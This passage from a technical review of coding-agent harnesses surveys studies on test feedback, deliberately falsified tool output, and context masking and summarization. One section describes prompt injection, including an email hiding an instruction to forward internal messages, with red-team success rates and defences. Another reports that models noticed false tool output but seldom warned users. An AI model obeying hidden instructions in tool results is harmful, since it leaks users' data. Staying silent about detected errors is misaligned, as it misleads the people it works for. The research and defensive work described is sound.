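Several later studies come close to repeating the experiment by Lin and colleagues, but none withholds execution from a newer model on a large, unfamiliar project. For example, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) restricted the tools available to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents could still run code, so the study compares ways of executing it.

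*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on less familiar code. The agents wrote control software for a simulated microcontroller, a small computer used to operate machinery. In the easiest of five tasks, the software must switch a pump on when a tank is low, switch it off when the tank is full or the sensor stops reporting, and otherwise leave it as it is. Code for this task can look right but still fail when it runs against changing sensor readings.

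Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, for 15 runs per condition. In the first, it submitted one answer without tools for building and testing. In the second, it could build and test the software before its single submission. The third and fourth allowed repeated submissions to a hidden set of tests, which returned only pass or fail in the third and detailed errors in the fourth. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 13, 14, 15 and 14 runs, so it had almost no room to improve on its result in the first condition. The weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 4, 4, 8 and 10.

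The weaker model gained nothing from its own testing and improved only when a reliable outside check responded to its submissions. This matches the other experiments, but the outside check also came with extra attempts, and a run could end as soon as one passed. The samples are also small. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, for a model starting at about this level, 15 runs can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 49 percentage points or more, and the rise from 4 successes to 10 is 40 points.

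The best evidence on a newer model comes from adding feedback instead of removing it. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two agents. One read the issue and wrote a test without seeing any proposed fix. The harness accepted the test only if it failed on the old code. The other agent wrote a patch, received the test's output and could revise the patch up to five times, but could not change the test. Dividing the work prevents an agent from building the same misunderstanding into both its patch and its test. The table gives resolve rates in per cent. The official tests in the last column would not be available in real use.

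| Model that writes the patch | Benchmark | No added test | Test by the same model | Test by GPT-5.6 | Official tests as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | same | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | same | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

In the bottom row, feedback from Qwen's own tests lowered its score by 3.9 points, while tests from GPT-5.6 raised it by 4.1. The difference is probably due to test quality. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed on the official fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. A test that fails on the official fix can lead the agent to change a correct patch into a wrong one, which is the false alarm in the formal argument. Tao and colleagues later trained the Qwen model to write better tests, which raised its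 share of valid tests to 62.2%. With those tests, the original Qwen repair agent resolved 64.1% of the issues, more than it did without feedback.

Execution feedback can still help a strong model such as GPT-5.6. On SWE-bench Pro, feedback from the official tests raised its score by 11.8 points, while feedback from tests it wrote itself added only 0.7. Coverage may explain the difference, since each generated test concentrated on one behaviour, while a typical issue in Pro has three official tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in Verified. The comparison somewhat favours feedback, because the revisions used extra computation that could have gone into fresh attempts, and the official tests also help to decide the final score. Even so, GPT-5.6 could repair many of its failed patches once it had the right test, but it could seldom write that test itself on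 Pro, the harder benchmark.

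## Experiments that return false or hostile output

In the *ExecCritic* experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resolved fewer issues when it received feedback from its own tests, most of which were invalid, than when it had no added test. The faults in those tests were unintended, but in three 2026 studies researchers deliberately made a tool's output false, so they knew exactly what was wrong with it and could count how often the model passed the error on.

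These studies keep the agent's loop and change what the tool returns. A complete design has three conditions, in which the tool returns true results, no information or false results. The difference in score between the first two measures how much the tool helps, and the difference between the last two shows whether the agent would have done better without the tool. Comparing only true with false results mixes the two effects. Suppose an agent's score falls from 80% to 50% when the tool returns false results instead of true ones. If it also scores 50% with no information, it has only lost the tool's help, but if it scores 70%, the false results have also misled it.

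### Misleading search results

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used all three conditions. A ReAct agent had eight steps to answer questions from HotpotQA or check claims from FEVER by searching a small version of Wikipedia. In the misleading condition, the harness replaced the requested text with paragraphs from other pages. In the condition without information, the agent could still request searches but received no evidence, so this condition is an example of the blind loop. The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the FEVER scores are percentages of correct labels.

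| Task | Model | True results | No information | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Every model scored lower with misleading search results than with no information. GPT-4o is the most striking case because it could answer many of the questions from memory. True search results raised its score by 13.1 points, while misleading ones lowered it by 49.9.

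Belief in false text is probably only part of the explanation. With misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so many runs may have reached the limit while it was still looking for a relevant page. Random guessing among FEVER's three labels would score about 33%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often gave no usable label or answered that it didn't have enough information, instead of falling back on what it knew.

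Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests milder than replacing the results with unrelated paragraphs, using Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. When every search returned a page on a related topic without the answer, the model scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no information. When only the first search went wrong, it scored 39.1, not far below its score with true results. In another comparison, however, corrupting only the first result caused a large share of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B that corrupting every result caused. GPT-4o withstood one bad result much better than a series of them.

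A small trial with a calculator gave the same ordering. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% with a working calculator, 52% with no information and 14% with a calculator whose answers were off by roughly 10%. The faulty calculator gave the same wrong answer whenever the model repeated a calculation, so repetition could not expose the error.

### Wrong numbers from a code executor

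*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools, one of which ran Python code that the model had written. The models had to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions to three decimal places. The executor ran the code correctly, and the harness then altered every number in the printed output. In the mild version, it multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In the severe version, the factor could be as high as 101. In half the problems it also reversed the sign.

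On average, the models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5% of mild cases and 24.5% of severe ones. Rates varied widely between models; in mild cases, they were 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B, 8.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

A model can reasonably rely on a tool for a calculation it can't do alone, so Yang and colleagues also looked at only the problems that each model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Being able to solve a problem gave the models little protection, as they still gave the false answer in 33.5% of mild cases. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but when the tool returned false output, they got 49% to 60% of those problems wrong.

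Many of the models seem to have detected that something was wrong. In runs where the two Qwen reasoning models gave the false number, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. They warned the user in only 12 of those 528 runs. Some of the conflicts were minor, since the count includes remarks about rounding or formatting, but a model that wrote down the correct value had clearly done more than process the output superficially. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of three models also separated true from false results almost perfectly.

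The prompt told the models to use the executor, so some may have followed that instruction when they would otherwise have rejected the output. In one comparison, six models gave the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool and 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, but the lower rate shows that the models could reject these numbers.

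They could also have easily tested the executor with a program that printed 1. The harness altered every printed number, so the output would have revealed the fault. Rerunning the same code would have repeated the error, because the factor stayed the same throughout a problem.

In the earlier thirty-decision calculation, *f* was the share of right decisions that feedback spoils. It depends on how often the output is false and how often false output displaces a right decision. If the second rate is the 33.5% measured on arithmetic, a model that is right 97% of the time stops benefiting from feedback once about 6.6% of the output on its right decisions is false. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the limit is about 0.2%. These limits are a rough guide to programming, but they show that a small amount of false output could cancel the benefit of feedback for a strong model.

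### One false result at a time

A tool may also fail once and then work. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 31 mathematics problems with tools for calculation and algebra. The study didn't include a condition without information, so it can't show whether a false result was worse than none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the counts in brackets.

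| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True results | 100 (28 of 28) | 100 (31 of 31) |
| One false result | 72.4 (21 of 29) | 81.5 (22 of 27) |
| One false result, required review | 100 (28 of 28) | 100 (27 of 27) |
| One false result, optional second reviewer | 79.3 (23 of 29) | 80.0 (20 of 25) |
| One false result, optional check by another method | 79.3 (23 of 29) | 84.6 (22 of 26) |

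A single false result lowered Haiku's score by 27.6 percentage points and Sonnet's by 18.5. There were so few problems that the 95% ranges for their scores after a false result are wide and overlap, from 55% to 86% for Haiku and from 67% to 96% for Sonnet. Haiku failed eight problems and Sonnet five, a difference too small to show that the stronger model resists false output better.

For the required review, the harness intercepted the first answer and told the model to check its reasoning, its tool use and the answer before submitting again. In one run, Sonnet called a tool to evaluate 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and received 88/5. It worked out that the answer should be 16 and repeated the call, which returned 16 because the tool was wrong only once. In 11 of the 55 reviewed runs, the model repeated the identical call and received the true value, so some of the recovery may have come from a lucky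 retry rather than from spotting the error.

The optional checks helped little because the models seldom used them. They called the second reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the other checking tool in 19 of 55. When they did call one, the final answer was nearly always right, though they may have done so mainly when the error was obvious. A harness can make the check compulsory. Hermes, for example, rejects a final reply unless there is fresh evidence that changed code works. These problems were easy enough for the models to redo without a tool, so the perfect scores may not carry over to harder work.

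### How much applies to coding tools

Only the executor experiment involved running code, and each of its problems was a single expression. The other results come from searching, summarising and mathematics. They show that models can follow false observations even when these contradict what the models know, but how often this happens could be quite different in a software project.

Rates may be lower in programming. A coding agent sees many related observations, such as the source code, an error message and the output of several tests, and a false result is likely to conflict with some of them. The arithmetic rates also fell when the task had more context. On math word problems, seven models gave the false number in 21.5% of cases. Yang and colleagues also did not test the largest models with the code executor.

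Other differences may make false output harder to detect in coding tools. A model can redo a multiplication in its reasoning, but it can't work out the result of a large test suite. In the executor experiment, when false results kept the correct sign, the models accepted 20.5% of them for addition and 64.4% for multiplication, which is harder to do without a tool. Software faults also tend to persist. A test based on a misunderstanding of the issue fails in the same way every time, much like the faulty calculator that Zhang and colleagues used.

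The findings on web search apply more directly to coding agents, because they look up documentation and error messages on the web. In the main search experiment, the 14 models adopted a plausible false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer on their own. A smaller test put 90 questions to four stronger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). These models switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

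The third tool was a second model that read a document and reported on it, much as Claude Code's `WebFetch` has a smaller model read a web page. On questions about long documents, a false statement in the report led the main model to the corresponding wrong answer 94.7% of the time. The main model never saw the document, so it had almost nothing to check the report against. A harness that passes on only a summary leaves the main model in the same position.

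### Instructions hidden in observations

False output can mislead an agent about its task, and hostile output can give it a different one. A web page, source file or log enters the same context as the user's request. The harness labels it as a tool result, but the model reads everything in the context as text and may treat a sentence in the result as an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts such a sentence where an agent is likely to read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks the agent only to summarise the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

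The measured success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several earlier models. In coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time. Across coding, other tool use and control of a graphical desktop, the success rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the most resistant model from another developer. A separate safety filter passed about half of the coding runs to the older Opus 4.8, so the coding result doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

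Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting. The probes inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
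|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet it was easier to attack than Sonnet 5, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant. The successes were concentrated in particular scenarios. If each attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 98% of scenarios, but no attempt succeeded in 22 of the 40. An average rate can therefore obscure a few tasks in which an agent is very vulnerable. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have a harder job, because they don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts risk detection.

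OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with different attacks, so the rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material such as web pages, code repositories and tool responses. For attacks made openly in the user's own message, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 0.05%. These figures, too, come from test attempts and don't measure the odds of a breach in deployed use.

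Developers combine several defences against hostile output. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists sandboxing and training against prompt injections for its coding model. Training makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, while a sandbox limits what it can do if it follows one anyway. Claude Code's auto mode checks incoming tool results with probes and uses a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before the harness executes it. These defences help little against ordinary false output, because a wrong number contains no instruction for a probe to find, and an edit based on that number may look safe.

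### Too much trust and too little

An agent needs its tools' output to correct itself, but it can be misled if it believes all of it. Making a model more suspicious can therefore reduce its accuracy when the tools are working. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the share of false answers the models adopted fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but their accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every false answer avoided became a right one, this instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the search results were false.

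Asking the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls worked better, though the improvement was modest. Accuracy with true search results stayed at 94.2%, while adoption of false answers fell to 70.0%. With the code executor, adoption of false answers fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with true results did not drop.

A harness that filters out false results can also discard true ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each search twice and withheld the result if the two versions disagreed. The filter blocked every false result, but when 30% of results were false, it rejected about half of all results, including many true ones. Filtering raised the HotpotQA score of Qwen2.5-7B by up to 5.9 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B by up to 4.8. Llama could answer very few of the questions from memory, so it depended heavily on the search results.

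The better remedy is often to check something else. Suppose the tests in the catalogue repair had loaded an old installed copy of `products.py` instead of the edited file. They would keep failing after a correct edit, and an agent that believed them would start changing a formula that was already right. But an agent that had learned to dismiss failed tests would have missed the broken sales report in the actual repair. Rerunning the tests on the old copy would only produce the same failures, whereas printing the path of the file they loaded would reveal the problem.

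## Experiments that change what the model sees of the output

The harness controls how much of each observation the model sees and how long that text stays in the context. Observations make up most of what a coding agent reads. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran SWE-agent on 50 issues from SWE-bench Lite and found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step, with the model's reasoning and tool calls making up the rest. The share varies with the agent and the tasks. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026) reports 69% for a large collection of training runs.

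Much tool output goes stale during a run. The copy of a file in the context is out of date once the model edits the file, and the log of a failed test has little use once the test passes. In a plain loop, both stay in the context until the run ends. Experiments that remove old observations test how long tool output remains useful to the model.

### Masking, summaries and staged policies

Observation masking replaces old observations with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the most recent observations in full. Summarization uses a language model to replace whole steps, including the reasoning, with a summary. A staged policy masks first and summarizes only when masking no longer frees enough space.

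The catalogue repair shows the difference. Suppose the harness shortens its history after five steps and keeps the last two observations:

| Step | Tool call | Observation in the full history | Observation after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `products.py` | The text of the file | [5 lines omitted] |
| 2 | Edit `products.py` | Edit applied | [1 line omitted] |
| 3 | Run the tests | A 140-line log with one failure, in the sales report | [140 lines omitted] |
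| 4 | Search for `get_page` | The matching lines in `products.py` and `reports.py` | Unchanged |
| 5 | Edit `reports.py` | Edit applied | Unchanged |

With summarization, a text like this one replaces steps 1 to 3, and steps 4 and 5 follow in full:

```
Goal: page 1 of the catalogue leaves out the first ten products.
Files changed: products.py (get_page now uses number - 1).
Errors: the sales report lists 0 products instead of 10.
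Next step: search for other uses of get_page.
```

A staged policy would start with the masked version and, if the run went on much longer, replace the oldest steps with a summary.

After masking, the failure of the sales report is still in the context if the model's reasoning mentioned it at the time. The summary includes the failure, but a mistake in the summary would be hard to detect because the original log is gone. In both cases the model can run the tests again.

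Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because the reasoning and tool calls still accumulate. The table below extends the earlier cost example, in which the context starts at 6,000 tokens and each step adds 2,300, 84% of them from observations. Masking keeps the last ten observations and replaces each older one with a 20-token placeholder. When 31 steps have accumulated, summarization condenses the oldest 21 into 1,000 tokens and keeps the last ten.

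| Steps completed | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 40 | 98,000 | 41,000 | 51,000 |
| 100 | 236,000 | 64,000 | 44,000 |
| 200 | 466,000 | 103,000 | 32,000 |

With summaries, the context moves up and down between about 30,000 and 76,000 tokens, however long the run lasts.

### Compaction in Codex and Claude Code

Everyday tools usually wait until the context window is nearly full and then compact the history. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, list the approximate thresholds for the versions they tested:

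| Tool | Context window | Compacts at |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.50 | 200,000 tokens | 80%, or 160,000 tokens |
| Codex CLI 0.105.0 | 272,000 tokens | 90%, or 245,000 tokens |
| Gemini CLI 0.29.5 | 1 million tokens | 50%, or 500,000 tokens |

Codex has two methods of compacting context, according to an unofficial guide, *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026). With OpenAI's own Codex models, it sends the history to OpenAI's server, which returns an encrypted item. Codex can't read the item but includes it in the next request. With models from other providers, Codex uses a language model to write a plain-text summary, which a user could inspect.

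Codex can also compact the context in the middle of a user turn. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), it waits for all the tool results of the current step, then compacts and puts the user's request back into the shortened context.

Developers who build their own harness can use the same service. In an example from OpenAI's *Compaction*, the server compacts the conversation once it reaches 200,000 tokens. A harness can also use a command to request compaction at any time. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* shows this command with GPT-6 Astra.

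Deng and colleagues observed that Claude Code removes particular tool results first and summarizes the history later. According to *Context Compaction*, an unofficial description of the program's internals, it removes old results before every model call and writes a full summary when the context reaches about 83% of a 200,000-token window or 97% of a million-token window. The user can also request a summary by typing `/compact`, with instructions about what to keep. Anthropic also describes how a subagent, a second agent with its own context, can do a lot of reading without filling the main context.

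### Masking compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested masking and summarization in SWE-agent on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 steps per run. As in the illustration above, masking kept the ten most recent observations in full, while summarization kept the ten most recent steps in full and summarized older steps 21 at a time. The table gives the resolve rate in per cent, with the average cost per issue in brackets.

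| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

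In four of the five configurations, both methods cut the cost by 42% to 57%. The exception was Qwen3-32B with reasoning, whose runs had a median length of only 15 steps, so there was little to shorten.

Both methods lowered the resolve rate in two configurations, although the paper concludes that neither significantly lowers it. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the drops were small enough to be chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, masking lowered the rate by 4 points and summaries by 9, and both drops were significant in the paper's own tests. The 4-point drop could still be chance, since its p-value is 0.04 and it is one of ten comparisons, but the 9-point drop is much too large for that. With this model, summaries reduced the cost by more than half and the number of solved issues by more than a fifth.

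Summaries did no better than blanking out old results, which is surprising because a summary can preserve the important facts. One reason is that summaries made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a tidy summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They tried adding criticism of the agent's progress to each summary, but the runs became even longer and the resolve rate didn't improve. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

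Combining masking with summaries worked better on a small sample. With Qwen3-Coder on 50 issues, the harness masked old observations throughout and summarized only after a much longer stretch of 43 steps. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The resolve rate rose by 2.6 points, but that is only about one extra fix. Combining the two methods at their original settings raised costs.

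The best number of observations to keep also depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but sharply lowered the score in OpenHands, where masking matched summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58. They suspect the cause is how each harness treats failed edits. SWE-agent deletes attempts with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten observations in OpenHands may contain much less useful material.

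### One loop, five policies and four window sizes

Finding out when shortening is necessary requires comparisons in more than one window size. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (September 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues built a harness with a fixed loop and changed its other parts separately. They tested five ways of managing the context in windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, plus one version without a planning tool and one with only `bash`. With four models and two benchmarks, this made 176 settings.

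One policy kept the full history and ended the run with an error when the window overflowed. The others used masking, masking with a tool for recalling the hidden text, summaries, or all of these in stages. The staged policy began masking when the history filled 60% of the usable window and began summarizing at 85%. The table shows the resolve rate in per cent and the cost per issue on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the four models.

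| Window | Full history | Masking | Summaries | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0 ($0.31) | 44.9 ($1.29) | 46.3 ($1.02) | 45.7 ($0.94) |
| 64,000 | 34.3 ($0.90) | 50.4 ($1.34) | 51.1 ($1.19) | 49.3 ($1.14) |
| 96,000 | 45.2 ($1.23) | 50.1 ($1.45) | 51.1 ($1.47) | 50.9 ($1.30) |
| 128,000 | 48.1 ($1.42) | 50.8 ($1.55) | 50.0 ($1.57) | 50.9 ($1.48) |

Every form of shortening more than quadrupled the resolve rate in the smallest context window, while the average gain in the largest was 2.7 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the average gain fell from 9.5 points in the smallest window to 2.8 in the largest. Runs without shortening cost less in small windows mainly because they end early.

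Overflow explains most of this pattern. With the full history, 78.7% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. No run with shortening overflowed. Fan and colleagues had a language model label what the agent was doing at each step. In the smallest window, most runs with the full history ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. Shortening let the runs continue to editing and testing but hardly changed how the agents worked.

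Using one of the methods mattered much more than which one it was. The staged policy cost the least overall because early masking often made a summary unnecessary, but its resolve rate was about the same as the others'.

Models almost never used the recall tool, although it let them recover any hidden observation word for word, which should have given masking an advantage. In more than half of the 64 settings that included the tool, no run called it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task in the smallest window to 0.007 in the largest. Adding recall to masking raised the score in 15 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. The placeholder also included a note that the model could read the file or run the command again, which gives a current result instead of an old one.

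The planning tool, which kept a task list in view, reduced the median run of Nemotron-3 550B on SWE-bench Verified from 108 steps to 74. Most of the eliminated steps were checks after an edit. The cost fell by about 30% and the resolve rate by only 2 points, so much of the extra checking had added little, as in the experiments that withheld test results.

### Ready-made tools or a shell

The tools a harness offers also affect what the model sees. The SWE-agent paper tested this in 2024 by changing one part of its interface at a time, using a GPT-4 model on SWE-bench Lite. The agent resolved fewer issues when it had no special edit command, when the harness accepted edits with syntax errors, when the file viewer showed whole files instead of a limited window of lines, and when the context kept every old observation instead of the last five. It also resolved fewer issues with only a plain shell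 than with the full set of tools.

Fan and colleagues repeated the shell comparison with newer models. One version of their harness had `bash` and ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, while the other had only `bash` for this work. Both used the staged policy and the largest window. The table gives success rates in per cent and the cost per task.

| Model | Verified, all tools | Verified, `bash` only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, `bash` only |
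|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 ($0.09) | 10.2 ($0.03) | 13.5 ($0.14) | 3.4 ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 ($0.34) | 42.4 ($0.35) | 28.1 ($0.28) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 ($2.33) | 69.4 ($1.11) | 44.9 ($2.43) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 ($3.14) | 45.4 ($1.72) | 37.1 ($2.22) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

The smallest model depended on the ready-made tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its `bash`-only runs ended after it requested a tool that did not exist in that version, apparently from habits learned in training. The largest model did better with only the shell, and its runs on SWE-bench Verified cost about half as much. It combined several operations in one command and wrote larger pieces of code at once.

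However, skill with the shell isn't the same as general ability. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified with all the tools, but lost 23 points when it had only `bash`. In almost a third of those `bash`-only runs, it never edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most of its actions, removing the other tools raised its score by 6.7 points, although with only 89 tasks this gain could be due to chance.

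The two versions differed in what the model saw as well as in its commands. After an edit to a Python file, the ready-made tools reported problems such as syntax errors and undefined names. The shell did not, so a `bash`-only model had to run such checks itself. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of familiar commands from that of automatic feedback.

### Shorter results and interrupted stalls

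Masking removes an old result entirely, but a harness can also keep part of it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, August 2026) tested a rule that shortens older results once the context window is half full. The newest four results stay complete. Older ones keep only their beginning and end, and the older they are, the less text remains. In one run, this reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

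The same package also detected when the model was stalled, for example when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without making an edit, and told it to change its approach. The harness also corrected a few predictable problems with commands. The control version had none of these features and stopped when the full history filled the context window.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The table shows how many tasks each version solved.

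| Benchmark | Window in tokens | Tasks | Full history | Shortened results and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 183 | 5 | 5 |

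In the smallest window, the model with the package solved 34 tasks that it failed with the control version, and failed five that it solved with the control version. The package recovered about half of what the model lost when its window was small instead of large. Three other open models also solved more of the 169 tasks in that window with the package: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54.

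These results fit those of Fan and colleagues, but Lewis tested the package only as a whole, so we can't tell how much the interruptions contributed. The longer runs also took more model calls. In the smallest window, the agent made 6,517 with the package and 3,280 without it. The extra calls don't make the comparison unfair, since shortening is meant to let the work continue, but the gain came with more computation. Each version attempted each task once, so the study didn't measure variation between runs.

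FeatureBench, where the agent has to build new features, is a partial exception to the pattern. In the large window, the agent solved no additional tasks with the package, but the average share of required tests its code passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%. This comparison is weaker because the two versions came from different stages of the project.

### Old observations as learned vectors

Zou and colleagues tried to shorten old observations without deleting their content. A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. The model can also accept vectors that don't correspond to any token, so a separate encoder turns about 16 tokens of an old observation into one vector. The agent's own reasoning, its tool calls and the last three observations remain as text.

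The model has to learn to read these vectors, so Zou and colleagues trained it to make the same predictions from the compressed history as the original model made from the full text. They also trained it to keep its original behaviour on ordinary text. The table gives two small models' resolve rates, in per cent, on 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | SWE-Master-4B |
|---|---|---|
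| Original model, full text | 14.5 | 27.5 |
| Retrained model, full text | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Retrained model, old observations as vectors | 12.1 | 21.8 |
| Original model, masking | 12.2 | 17.6 |

The average context shrank by 43% for Qwen3-4B and 57% for SWE-Master-4B. For SWE-Master-4B, the vectors preserved more performance than masking did, though both were worse than full text. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors were no better than masking. Retraining caused part of the loss, since the retrained models also scored lower on full text.

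The method did best when the context window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the retrained Qwen model solved 42 of 199 issues with vectors and 22 with full text. Masking solved 26. The original model solved 31 with full text, and the difference between 31 and 42 narrowly missed statistical significance.

The vectors preserve the gist of an observation better than its wording. Zou and colleagues tested the encoding on 358 strings that agents had later quoted in their actions, and the model could reproduce only 15.1% of them exactly. An edit tool that requires an exact match would reject most of the rest. Zou and colleagues therefore keep the last three observations as text. When they compressed those too, SWE-Master-4B solved 51 issues instead of 111. Coding agents seem to depend heavily on the exact text of the latest few observations and much less on that of older ones, which they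 can usually read again.

### Editing old text breaks the cache

Every method that changes old text conflicts with prompt caching. Masking one observation at a time is the worst case because, at each step, the harness replaces another observation with a placeholder and the server has to process everything after that point again.

In the earlier illustration, masking roughly doubles the cost of a request after 40 steps, even though it removes more than half the text. With the full history, the request contains 98,000 tokens. All but the newest 2,300 are in the cache at a tenth of the normal price, so the request costs as much as about 11,900 full-price tokens. With masking, the request has only 41,000 tokens, but about 23,000 of them come after the change and are charged at full price, so it costs as much as 24,800 full-price tokens. On these assumptions, a masked request becomes cheaper only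 after about 108 steps, and masking lowers the total cost of a run only if the run lasts more than about 200.

Zou and colleagues found the same conflict. With SWE-Master-4B, masking reduced the tokens the model read per run from 4.40 million to 1.64 million, but the estimated computation rose by 8% because the server could reuse less of its earlier work.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also noticed that masking used the cache less effectively, but it still halved the cost in most configurations of their main experiment. Their runs could last 250 steps, and a few very long runs can dominate an average. The price list they used for Qwen3-32B had no discount for cached text, which made keeping the full history look unusually expensive. At current prices for cached text, the saving could be much smaller or disappear in short runs.

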